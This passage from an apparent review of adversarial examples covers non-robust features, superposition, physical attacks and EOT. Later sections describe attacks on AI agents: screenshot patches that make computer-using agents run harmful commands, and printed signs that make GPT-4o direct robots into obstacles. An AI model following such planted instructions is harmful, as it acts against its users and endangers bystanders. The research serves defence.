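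Ordinary training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as an animal's ears. On this view, an adversarial perturbation adds patterns that really do predict the wrong class but that people don't notice. The perturbation also works on other models because networks trained separately on similar data learn the same patterns.

To test this, they built a training set in which only the perturbations could teach a network anything correct:

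1. Take a training image, such as a photograph of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary trained network classify the image as a cat.
3. Store the altered image under the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result in the ordinary way.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

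In one version, each target class was random, so an image's visible content was unrelated to its label. In the other, the target depended on the true class, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content of this second set would classify real dogs as cats and fail the test.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
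| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network learned to recognise real cats from the perturbations, which it could not have done if they merely exploited quirks of the network that produced them. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore contain patterns that also appear in real photographs of cats.

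Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from this dataset, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The theory predicts this pattern, but five designs are a small sample.

In a 2019 discussion of the paper in the online journal Distill, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. He found that this leak could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It can't explain the 43.7%, since the robust features in that set point to the wrong answer. Another contributor, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial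 examples can have other causes, but they take Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer also carried no useful signal.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether these patterns are useful outside ordinary supervised training. Using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they made one version of CIFAR-10 that kept the features of an adversarially trained network and another that kept those of an ordinary one. They then trained networks on each version in four ways. One was supervised, and the other three used no labels and trained the network to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches or remove noise. To measure how much the networks trained without labels had learned about the classes, they trained a linear classifier on each network's output.

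Li and colleagues' score divides the resulting accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images. In the worst of the four cases, the robust version scored 0.791 and the non-robust version 0.307. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised designs but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

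This weakens the claim that the data alone explain the effect. If the presence of the patterns in the data were enough, other ways of training should have made better use of them. The relabelling experiment still clearly shows that supervised networks learned something true about real images.

Li and colleagues also re-examined a related finding by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on images stripped of non-robust features gives a fairly robust network. In one of the new tests, such a network had only 12.37% accuracy against AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Removing non-robust features from the data evidently leaves much of the vulnerability in place.

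### Features that share directions

More recent work looks for the remaining cause in how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 512 units has 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but the network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. The price is interference. If feature i has direction vᵢ, scaled to length 1, and strength aᵢ, the network reads the strength of feature j as

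aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. But if 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, an attacker who raises each by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading, although feature j itself is absent. Small changes add up here as they do in the linear argument, but the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. This account would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since they combine many unrelated features.

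Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers that serve as evidence for different classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A small linear network compressed this evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes, which made the classes' representations overlap. Because the correct label can be recomputed after every change, they could confirm that an attack had caused a real mistake. For networks with 6 to 90 classes, PGD found perturbations whose directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps vanished and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

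They also measured how often attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. If two networks arrange their features in the same pattern, apart from a rotation, the same perturbation is optimal for both. With seven classes compressed into two dimensions, 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent of each other, because each network learned its own arrangement. The rate was 33% when inputs were active in pairs. It was 98% when all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, because the networks then learned nearly identical arrangements.

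The results for image classifiers are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four datasets of small images and narrowed the layer before the output. When they squeezed CIFAR-10's ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay raised the correlation without any narrowing, apparently because it leads the network to use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

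Gorton and Lewis go further and consider whether superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't vary superposition directly in a real image network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 versions that had been made robust to different degrees. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, which should be easier when the features overlap less. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

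In a further test on 100,000 images, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. FGSM raised it only to 128 but also fools ordinary ImageNet networks, so an attack can succeed without a large increase in active features. Reconstruction error is also an indirect measure, since other differences between the networks could affect it. The experiments make superposition a plausible contributor in real networks, but they don't show how much it contributes.

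### Human perception of the same perturbations

If perturbations carry real evidence about a class, people might respond to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the image as the eye does. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32 grey levels, enough to be noticeable. Participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped perturbation was just as strong, but it changed the answers of two test networks in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

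Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the control pictures. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data and give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the average increase in errors over the control. Some of this increase may occur because a strong perturbation can hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Other participants, who had unlimited time, still made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls. In a better test, Elsayed's team showed people pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and they chose the targeted class more often than chance.

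Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 grey levels. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants compared two altered versions of the same picture. In one experiment, the picture showed neither a cat nor a truck, but one version had been altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Their choices for the same pair changed with the question, so they were not just picking the sharper or less distorted version.

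Averaged over the four perturbation budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two (95% confidence intervals). At 2 grey levels, people in the cat-or-truck experiment made the predicted choice in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to compute the perturbations.

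Studies disagree about how closely people's judgments of adversarial images match those of machines. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess which label a machine gives to such images. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. Many of the images in these studies were artificial patterns or had conspicuous changes, so the results have little bearing on the later experiments with faint perturbations.

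Perturbations therefore do affect human perception, although they rarely change how people label pictures: participants made few mistakes when naming what an altered picture showed, even at 16 grey levels. A slight bias in the direction that networks favour is hard to explain if perturbations exploit only the quirks of one network. It fits the idea that the perturbations contain patterns found in natural images, which is also how Veerabadran and colleagues interpret it.

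### Separating the explanations of transfer

| Explanation | When perturbations should transfer |
|---|---|
| Rare pockets | no prediction |
| Too much linearity | when networks learn similar weights |
| Tilted boundaries | only if networks tilt in the same directions |
| High-dimensional geometry | no prediction |
| Non-robust features | when networks learn the same brittle patterns from the data |
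| Superposition | when networks pack their features in similar arrangements |

The non-robust features and superposition explanations are hard to tell apart because networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns and arrange them in similar ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the relabelling result, because an attack activates useful parts of the network in combinations that interfere with each other. The two explanations differ on what happens when the data stay the same but the network packs its features differently. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

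Gorton and Lewis measured transfer only on the artificial task, but their narrowed image classifiers could be used to test directly whether interference causes it. An experimenter could train pairs of image networks on the same pictures, widen the layer before the output step by step, and record how many attacks carry over at each width. If interference in that layer causes transfer, the rate should fall as the overlaps shrink, but if brittle patterns in the data cause it, the rate should stay about the same. The networks would need equal accuracy at every width, since a poor classifier is easy to fool for other reasons. A complete test would also have to control the overlaps in earlier layers, and Gorton and Lewis say no method for this exists in real networks.

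## What changes when the input passes through a camera

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples on paper, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. Few pixel values in such a photograph match those the attack computed. They did nothing to make the perturbations more robust to this process, because they wanted to find out how many of the examples would still fool the network.

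### From printer to phone

They attacked Inception v3 with full access to its weights. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method and the targeted version that aims for the least likely label, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. Even at 16, people see the perturbation only as slight noise, if they notice it at all. Each test had five steps:

1. Lay out pairs of original and altered pictures on a page, with a QR code in each corner.
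2. Print the page on an office printer at 600 dots per inch.
3. Photograph the page by hand with a Nexus 5x phone.
4. Use software to find the QR codes, correct the perspective and cut out each picture as a square of its original size.
5. Give the cut-out pictures to the network.

The researchers discarded any photograph in which the software couldn't find a QR code, usually 3% to 6% of the pictures and never more than 10%. They took the photographs in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, but did not carefully control the lighting, distance or angle.

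The experiment used two sets of 102 pictures. For the average case, the pictures were chosen at random and included some that the network got wrong without any attack and some on which the attack failed. For the prefiltered case, the set contained only pictures for which the digital attack had clearly worked. The network had labelled each original correctly, but it gave the altered version a wrong label with at least 80% confidence and did not have the correct label among its top five guesses. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who tries many pictures on a copy of the model and prints only the most promising ones.

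### The destruction rate

To measure how much of an attack is lost, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. It is the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly again after some transformation T, such as printing and photographing:

d = Σₖ C(xₖ) (1 − C(x′ₖ)) C(T(x′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(xₖ) (1 − C(x′ₖ))

Here xₖ is an original picture, x′ₖ is its altered version, and C is 1 if the network gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is the number of pictures on which the digital attack worked, and the numerator is the number of those that the network labels correctly again after the transformation.

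For example, suppose a network labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack changes the label of 80 of those 90. If the network labels 20 of the 80 correctly after they are photographed, the destruction rate is 20/80 = 25%, and 60 errors remain. A second attack might change the label of only 40 pictures, 4 of which are labelled correctly again after being photographed. Its destruction rate is 10%, but it leaves only 36 errors, so a lower rate doesn't always mean a more effective attack.

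### What survived

The table shows the share of photographs the network labelled correctly and the destruction rates. In the prefiltered case, the attack had worked on almost every picture, so the destruction rate equals the accuracy on the altered photographs.

| Attack | ε | Average: originals correct | Average: altered correct | Average: destruction rate | Prefiltered: originals correct | Prefiltered: altered correct = destruction rate |
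|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 8 | 70.6% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 77.1% | 14.6% |
| FGSM | 4 | 72.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 81.4% | 32.4% |
| FGSM | 2 | 65.7% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 88.9% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 72.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 89.2% | 64.7% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 63.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 92.2% | 77.5% |
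| Basic iterative | 2 | 70.7% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| Least likely label | 16 | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Least likely label | 8 | 76.5% | 69.6% | 86.3% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| Least likely label | 4 | 76.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| Least likely label | 2 | 71.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

FGSM perturbations with the largest budget survived being photographed best. In the prefiltered case, the network mislabelled 94.9% of the photographs of altered pictures, compared with 18.2% of the photographs of the originals. Kurakin and colleagues estimate that an attacker using this method on random pictures could get about two thirds of the photographs mislabelled. But the network also mislabelled a fifth of the photographs of unaltered pictures, so the perturbation added about 43 percentage points.

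The attack aimed at the least likely label had been by far the strongest digitally. At ε = 16 it left only 1% of the random pictures correctly labelled, but after the pictures were printed and photographed, the network labelled 60% correctly. At ε = 2 and 4, the attack had almost no effect on the photographs. In the prefiltered case at ε = 2, the network did slightly better on photographs of the altered pictures (93.1%) than on photographs of the originals (92.2%). The destruction rate of 93.1% suggests that about 7% of the examples survived, but the camera alone caused about as many errors in the originals. The results count only whether the correct label came back, not how often the network still gave the label the attacker wanted.

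The average-case rates are calculated from few pictures. At ε = 2, FGSM had changed a correct label to a wrong one for only about 37 of the 102 pictures, so its destruction rate has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points. Small differences between rows may therefore be due to chance.

Prefiltering made the iterative attacks less likely to survive being photographed, which Kurakin and colleagues did not expect. At ε = 16, the destruction rate of the basic iterative method rose from 40.4% for random pictures to 60.0% for the confident errors, while FGSM's fell from 12.5% to 5.1%. They suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence by adapting closely to exact pixel values, and that photographing the image destroys these adaptations. An attacker therefore can't assume that the most confident digital error is the best one to print.

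### Which distortions do the damage

Printing, photographing and cropping a picture distorts it in several ways at once. To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues used software to apply one distortion at a time to adversarial versions of 1,000 pictures, all with ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method, and less than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression did more damage, destroying up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks, but no distortion destroyed every example.

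The difference makes sense mathematically. A change in contrast multiplies every pixel by some number a, and a change in brightness adds some number b. As long as no value hits the limits of the scale, the altered picture x + r becomes

a(x + r) + b = (ax + b) + ar

so the perturbation keeps its pattern and only its strength changes. Blurring mixes neighbouring pixels. Suppose it replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the pixel to its right. A fine perturbation of +8, −8, +8, −8 then cancels to zero, while a coarser one of +8, +8, −8, −8 becomes +8, 0, −8 and partly survives. JPEG compression also removes fine detail, since that is how it saves space.

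Kurakin and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the one-step attack survived better than the iterative ones, whose perturbations are subtler. An iterative perturbation can also be weaker overall at the same ε, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, while an iterative attack may change many pixels by less. This difference in size can hardly be the whole explanation, because in the prefiltered case FGSM at ε = 2 had a lower destruction rate than the basic iterative method at ε = 16. But the filter selected different pictures for each attack, and in the average case FGSM at ε = 2 had the higher rate. A cleaner test would use the same pictures for both attacks and match the perturbations by L2 norm.

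### What the experiment left out

Kurakin and colleagues point out that these results are a lower bound in one respect, because an attack that takes the camera into account should survive more often. In other respects the conditions favoured the attacker. The printout faced the camera, the perturbation covered the whole picture, and software cropped the picture and restored its shape and size before the network processed it. A camera in a car or on a building doesn't make these corrections, and it would capture the picture at an angle, probably much smaller, and surrounded by other things.

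The main experiment also required full access to the model. To show that full access isn't always necessary, Kurakin and colleagues held several printed pictures up to a phone app that ran a different classifier. The app recognised the original picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the altered versions. They repeated this live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking event, but did not measure how often it worked.

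Sharif and colleagues were working on a similar problem at the same time, using printed glasses to mislead face recognition. Their paper appeared after that of Kurakin and colleagues, but they had submitted it to a conference earlier. Unlike Kurakin and colleagues, they adapted their attack to printing and photography and made large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes to all of them.

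An earlier, less systematic observation involved "fooling" images, which look like noise or abstract patterns to people but which a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Kurakin and colleagues credit Dileep George with noticing that photographs of such images misled networks too. However, fooling images have no correct label, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) excludes them by defining an adversarial example as one that resembles a valid input to a human. They also don't have to hide a fine perturbation in an ordinary photograph, so their success after being photographed was weak evidence that small perturbations would still work through a camera.

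### Digital and physical conditions compared

The printed pages fall between a file that the attacker sends to a model and an object that the attacker leaves in a street.

| Condition | Picture sent as a file | Printed page in the 2016 test | Object in an open scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can alter | every pixel value | every part of the picture, within the limits of the printer | one object's surface, or the light on it |
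| What lies between attacker and model | at most file compression and resizing | ink, paper, room light, lens, sensor, the phone's image processing, cropping | ink or paint, changing distance and angle, weather, lens, sensor, image processing |
| Background | part of the attacker's picture | removed by the cropping software | mostly beyond the attacker's control |
| Frames that must succeed | one | one | often many, as the camera or the object moves |
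| Retrying | cheap, unless the service limits or monitors queries | cheap, with a new photograph or printout | slow, since the attacker must remake or move the object and may get only one chance |
| What bystanders see | usually nothing | a slightly noisy picture | the object, which may look odd |

The number of frames and the chance to retry can matter as much as the camera, so the same success rate can have very different consequences in physical and digital attacks. If an object misleads a model in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, it misleads the model in ten frames in a row only 35% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring ones share nearly the same light and angle, so successes and failures tend to come in runs. An attacker who can keep submitting files needs just one success, and an attack that works one time in ten succeeds at least once in ten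 independent tries 65% of the time.

An attack on a system with a camera can be digital. In their survey *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) class an attack as digital if it intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it. The attacker changes the data after the camera captures the image, so distance, light and the sensor can't weaken the change.

The survey also lists a 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues as digital, although they printed the patch, which hides people from a detector, and held it in front of a camera as well. Because the same method can be tested both digitally and physically, the label is more useful for a test than for a method.

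### Patches that have to survive a screenshot

Some attacks involve no camera but still don't give the attacker full control over the model's input. Computer-using agents, for example, carry out tasks on a person's computer by taking screenshots and deciding where to click and what to type. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, makes these decisions. An attacker who posts a picture on social media controls only the part of the screenshot where the picture appears.

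Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, computed small perturbations for such pictures. The patch covered about one-seventh of the screen, either in the middle of a desktop background or as the image in a social media post. Before the model sees a screenshot, a program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons, text and images and writes a description of each. The system then resizes the screenshot. The attack had to deal with each of these steps:

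- The perturbation could change only pixels inside the patch, by whole grey levels and within an L-infinity budget.
- The parser has no gradient to follow. Aichberger and colleagues ran it first, placed the patch where there were no boxes, and checked regularly that the perturbation had not caused the parser to draw new ones.
- The resizing step may not have a usable gradient either, so they replaced it with an approximation that does.

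They then ran PGD until the model assigned more than 99% probability to every token (word or word fragment) in each of two harmful commands. The 33-token command filled the computer's memory with junk, and the 52-token command opened a pornographic website.

A patch computed for one user request and one screenshot always worked on that combination. When the model was set to choose its most likely output, the patch also worked for 57% to 100% of new requests on the same screenshot, depending on the setting and the command. It never worked on new screenshots. Moving the desktop icons or showing different posts was enough to make it fail, even though no ink, lens or changing light had weakened it. The camera is therefore only one reason why digital perturbations fail outside the conditions they were computed for, since a change in the rest of the picture can also make them fail.

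Each patch that Aichberger and colleagues optimised over 12 requests and 12 screenshots worked on every new combination they tried under the same setting. The optimisation took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a single combination. The success rate fell to between 75% and 90% when the output was more random. Switching to a parser not used in the optimisation reduced it to between 40% and 98%, even without that randomness. A patch optimised for three models together worked on all three but failed on a fourth from the same Llama 3.2 series, so an attacker has to know or guess which model the victim's agent uses.

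Aichberger and colleagues also tested the patches partway through a task, after the agent had opened a browser and found the social media site. On new screenshots, the patches worked in 42% of cases for one command and 67% for the other. The researchers placed the patches directly on the screenshots, so they didn't test whether a patch would survive a website's compression of uploaded pictures. They list recompression and blurring among the possible defences, which fits the 2016 tests with JPEG and blur, but warn that such processing could also make the agent less accurate.

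In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in conditions closer to ordinary browsing. They placed optimised patches on live web pages they controlled and on a local copy of a Chinese programming site, and tested five openly available agents or models. In some of the successful attacks, the agent ran a harmful command and then returned to the user's task, so the user would see no sign of an attack in the finished task.

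Patches on a screen are best classed as digital, since the attacker chooses pixel values and no sensor measures a scene. But the mathematics is similar to that of a physical attack. The model receives x′ = c(s′, v), where c now stands for the software that displays, captures and resizes the page, and v for everything else on the screen. The rest of the screen may change less predictably than the light in a room, but the software works the same way every time, which a camera and its surroundings seldom do.

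### Perturbed pictures for vision-language models

A person can also give a perturbed picture directly to a vision-language model. The attack then works much as it does on a classifier, except that the target is a whole text instead of one label. For a text with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the attacker lowers the loss

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | picture, prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Producing a long text exactly is hard because every token has to be right. If each token has a probability of 99%, the model has about a 72% chance (0.99³³) of writing a 33-token text in full, and about a 59% chance for a 52-token text.

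Aichberger and colleagues describe earlier work by Bailey and others, who used pictures of this kind to make a model call software tools, for example to e-mail private data to the attacker. This was an ordinary digital attack on a new kind of model, because the attacker controlled the entire picture and it reached the model directly. If someone printed the same picture and a robot photographed it, the attack would be physical, regardless of the kind of model or the harm it could do.

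A test on simulated drone pictures suggests a perturbation confined to part of a scene has less influence on such a model. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tried to make the model LLaVA choose an unsafe roof for an emergency landing. They optimised a patch with full access to the model's weights and inserted it into the pictures digitally. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture, enough to hide most of the landing area, worked 10% of the time. One covering 64% worked 40% of the time, but nobody could put up something that large unnoticed. They think the model's step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to mislead, although their patch targeted only the final answer.

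### Signs that a model reads and obeys

In the main attack by Burbano and colleagues, which they call "command hijacking", the attacker writes an instruction in plain words on a sign where a robot's camera will see it. The vision-language model that makes the robot's decisions treats the words as a command. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but can send it pictures and see its answers.

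The search for a sign has two stages. First, a language model generates short phrases, the researchers insert each one into several pictures of the scene, and the results guide the next phrase. Then the researchers choose the phrase and its colours together by testing random combinations, keeping the most effective ones, and sampling more like them.

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, the second of which has public weights. Each figure is the share of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

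| Test | How the sign got into the picture | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses the crowded roof | added digitally | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Drone takes another car for the police car it is looking for | added digitally | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Car carries out an unsafe manoeuvre | added digitally | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Small robot car drives on, sign on the obstacle ahead | printed and photographed | 87.8% | 54.3% |
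| Small robot car drives on, sign beside the obstacle | printed and photographed | 92.5% | 42.1% |
| Small robot car drives on, no sign | no sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's own report, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (January 2026), gives 95.5% for the police car test and 68.1% for the drone landing, but the paper's detailed results support 92.5% at best for the first and 72.8% for the second. According to the report, the drone tests took place in simulators and the main driving tests used photographs of real roads. Only the tests with the small robot car, in the corridors of a university building, involved a physical attack.

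For GPT-4o, the printed signs worked about as well as the digital ones. This result differs sharply from the losses in the 2016 experiment, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. A printed word has large, high-contrast shapes and stays legible under many conditions that wipe out a fine perturbation. When Burbano and colleagues added artificial rain to the drone pictures, the signs still worked in 62.5% to 80% of cases.

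GPT-4o's answers suggest that it saw the scene correctly but that a sign on the obstacle changed its decision. When the sign told the robot car to proceed, GPT-4o reported a vehicle ahead, read the sign, and noted that driving forward could cause a collision. It still told the car to drive on, because the sign suggested this was safe. A model's stated reasons aren't a reliable account of how it reached its answer, but GPT-4o's description of the scene was accurate. The patch attack on LLaVA, by contrast, disrupted what the model saw. In the published examples, LLaVA misdescribed the roofs, and one reply was full of meaningless fragments.

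The sign's colours also affect the results, which reading alone doesn't explain. In one driving scene, a sign saying "Proceed" failed in one set of colours and worked in another. In the landing test with GPT-4o, a plain sign worked in 25.5% of pictures and one with optimised colours in 72.8%. The choice of words mattered more overall, but colours that leave the words legible should make little difference if the model only has to read them. According to UC Santa Cruz, the researchers don't yet know why colour has this effect.

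A printed sign of this kind is a physical attack, and it fits the general definition of an adversarial example. But it isn't always clear that the model has misperceived anything. In the police car test, the attacker wrote "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on an ordinary car, which might deceive a person too. Bystanders can also read the signs easily, although Burbano and colleagues made versions in Chinese, Spanish and a Spanish-English mix that would be less obvious to some people.

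These attacks also need a different defence. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task. Making a model less sensitive to small pixel changes would not stop it from following a sign it has read correctly. A robot also cannot ignore all text, because a self-driving car has to obey a road worker's stop sign.

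## Optimising one perturbation over many viewing conditions

A car approaching a stop sign records it many times, from changing distances and slightly different angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that these changes are enough to defeat an adversarial attack.

### The objection from movement

Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They used 100 to attack YOLO, a widely used object detector, with FGSM, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS. To favour the attacks, they allowed large perturbations, up to 51 grey levels per pixel for FGSM. This was about three times the largest budget in the print-and-photograph experiment of 2016. They cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the pages from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because a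 real stop sign is much larger than an A4 page, they compared these distances to a car camera being a few metres from the sign.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the two stronger attacks hid about half of the signs that YOLO would otherwise have found. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. The iterative attack's destruction rate rose from 32% at half a metre to 86% at 1.5 metres. These rates appear to count only signs whose unaltered print YOLO had found at the same distance. If so, they represent 21 of 65 signs and 24 of 28. Theריsecond sample is small because YOLO missed most small signs even unaltered.

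Lu and colleagues also altered 30 signs to fool a traffic sign classifier, and in this case the attack worked better from further away. At 0.5 metres, 47% of the signs altered with FGSM were still detected, compared with 67% of the unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 7% and 30%. They think this happened because these perturbations were coarser, so more of the pattern remained visible from further away. On their account, a perturbation works best at one distance and less well from closer or further away.

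Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames per second. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. A majority vote over recent frames would remove such an error. They concluded that an attack which works only within a small range of distances does not seriously endanger a self-driving car.

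Lu and colleagues barely tested angle. In a laboratory trial at about 20 centimetres, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a toilet from only one angle. They also concede that their attack on YOLO wasted effort because it tried to change the detector's entire output, including box positions, instead of just the "stop sign" score. More importantly, they computed each perturbation for one fixed picture. The experiment therefore shows that such perturbations don't survive movement, but it doesn't rule out others that could. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

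### Averaging over views

Within about a week, OpenAI responded to the claim about self-driving cars in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), which presented images that fooled a classifier at many scales and angles. OpenAI agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an adversarial picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 stopped Inception v3 from classifying it as a desktop computer. This enlargement moves the edges of the picture by about a third of a pixel on the network's 299-pixel-wide input. To make the attack withstand rescaling, OpenAI included rescaling in the optimisation, running projected gradient descent against a large set of classifiers that each rescaled the picture at random before labelling it. OpenAI later added random rotations, shifts and noise.

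Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which first appeared in 2017, turned this into a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT). They start from the usual digital objective for a target label l:

maximise log P(l | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here d is the number of pixel values. EOT replaces the single picture with everything the camera might make of it:

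maximise E_{t∼T} [log P(l | t(x′))] subject to E_{t∼T} [d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]^d

In the second condition, d(·, ·) is a distance between two pictures. Each t is a transformation, such as "rotate by 10 degrees and darken slightly", that turns what the attacker controls into what the model receives. T is a probability distribution over transformations, which represents the conditions the attacker expects and how often. E is the average over transformations drawn from T.

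A small invented example shows what the average changes. Suppose an attacker can make two changes to an object, a and b, each between −0.5 and 0.5. A model sees the object from two views, and it recognises the object whenever its margin is positive:

- View A: 1 − 2a − 6b
- View B: 1 + 4a − 5b

With no changes, both margins are 1. An attacker who optimises only for view A chooses a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which lowers the margin there to −3. But the margin in view B is then 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the model still recognises the object from there. The average of the two margins is 1 + a − 5.5b, which is lowest at a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. These values give margins of −1 in view A and −3.5 in view B. The attack has less effect in view A than before, but still enough to make the model fail, and it now succeeds in view B too.

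A low average margin doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds in every view. The first solution has an average margin of −1.25 but fails in view B. The logarithm in the EOT objective helps prevent this by heavily penalising views where the target label has a low probability. If the target label has a probability of 0.5 in both of two views, the average logarithm is −0.69. If it has 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other, the average is −2.31, so the first case scores higher.

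### Sampling, and a gradient through the renderer

Nobody can compute the average over all distances, angles and light levels exactly, so Athalye and colleagues estimate it. At each step they draw some transformations at random, compute the gradient for each and follow the mean. In the example above, a step that samples view A pushes a upwards, and a step that samples view B pushes it downwards twice as hard. Both views push b upwards, so over many steps a falls and b rises.

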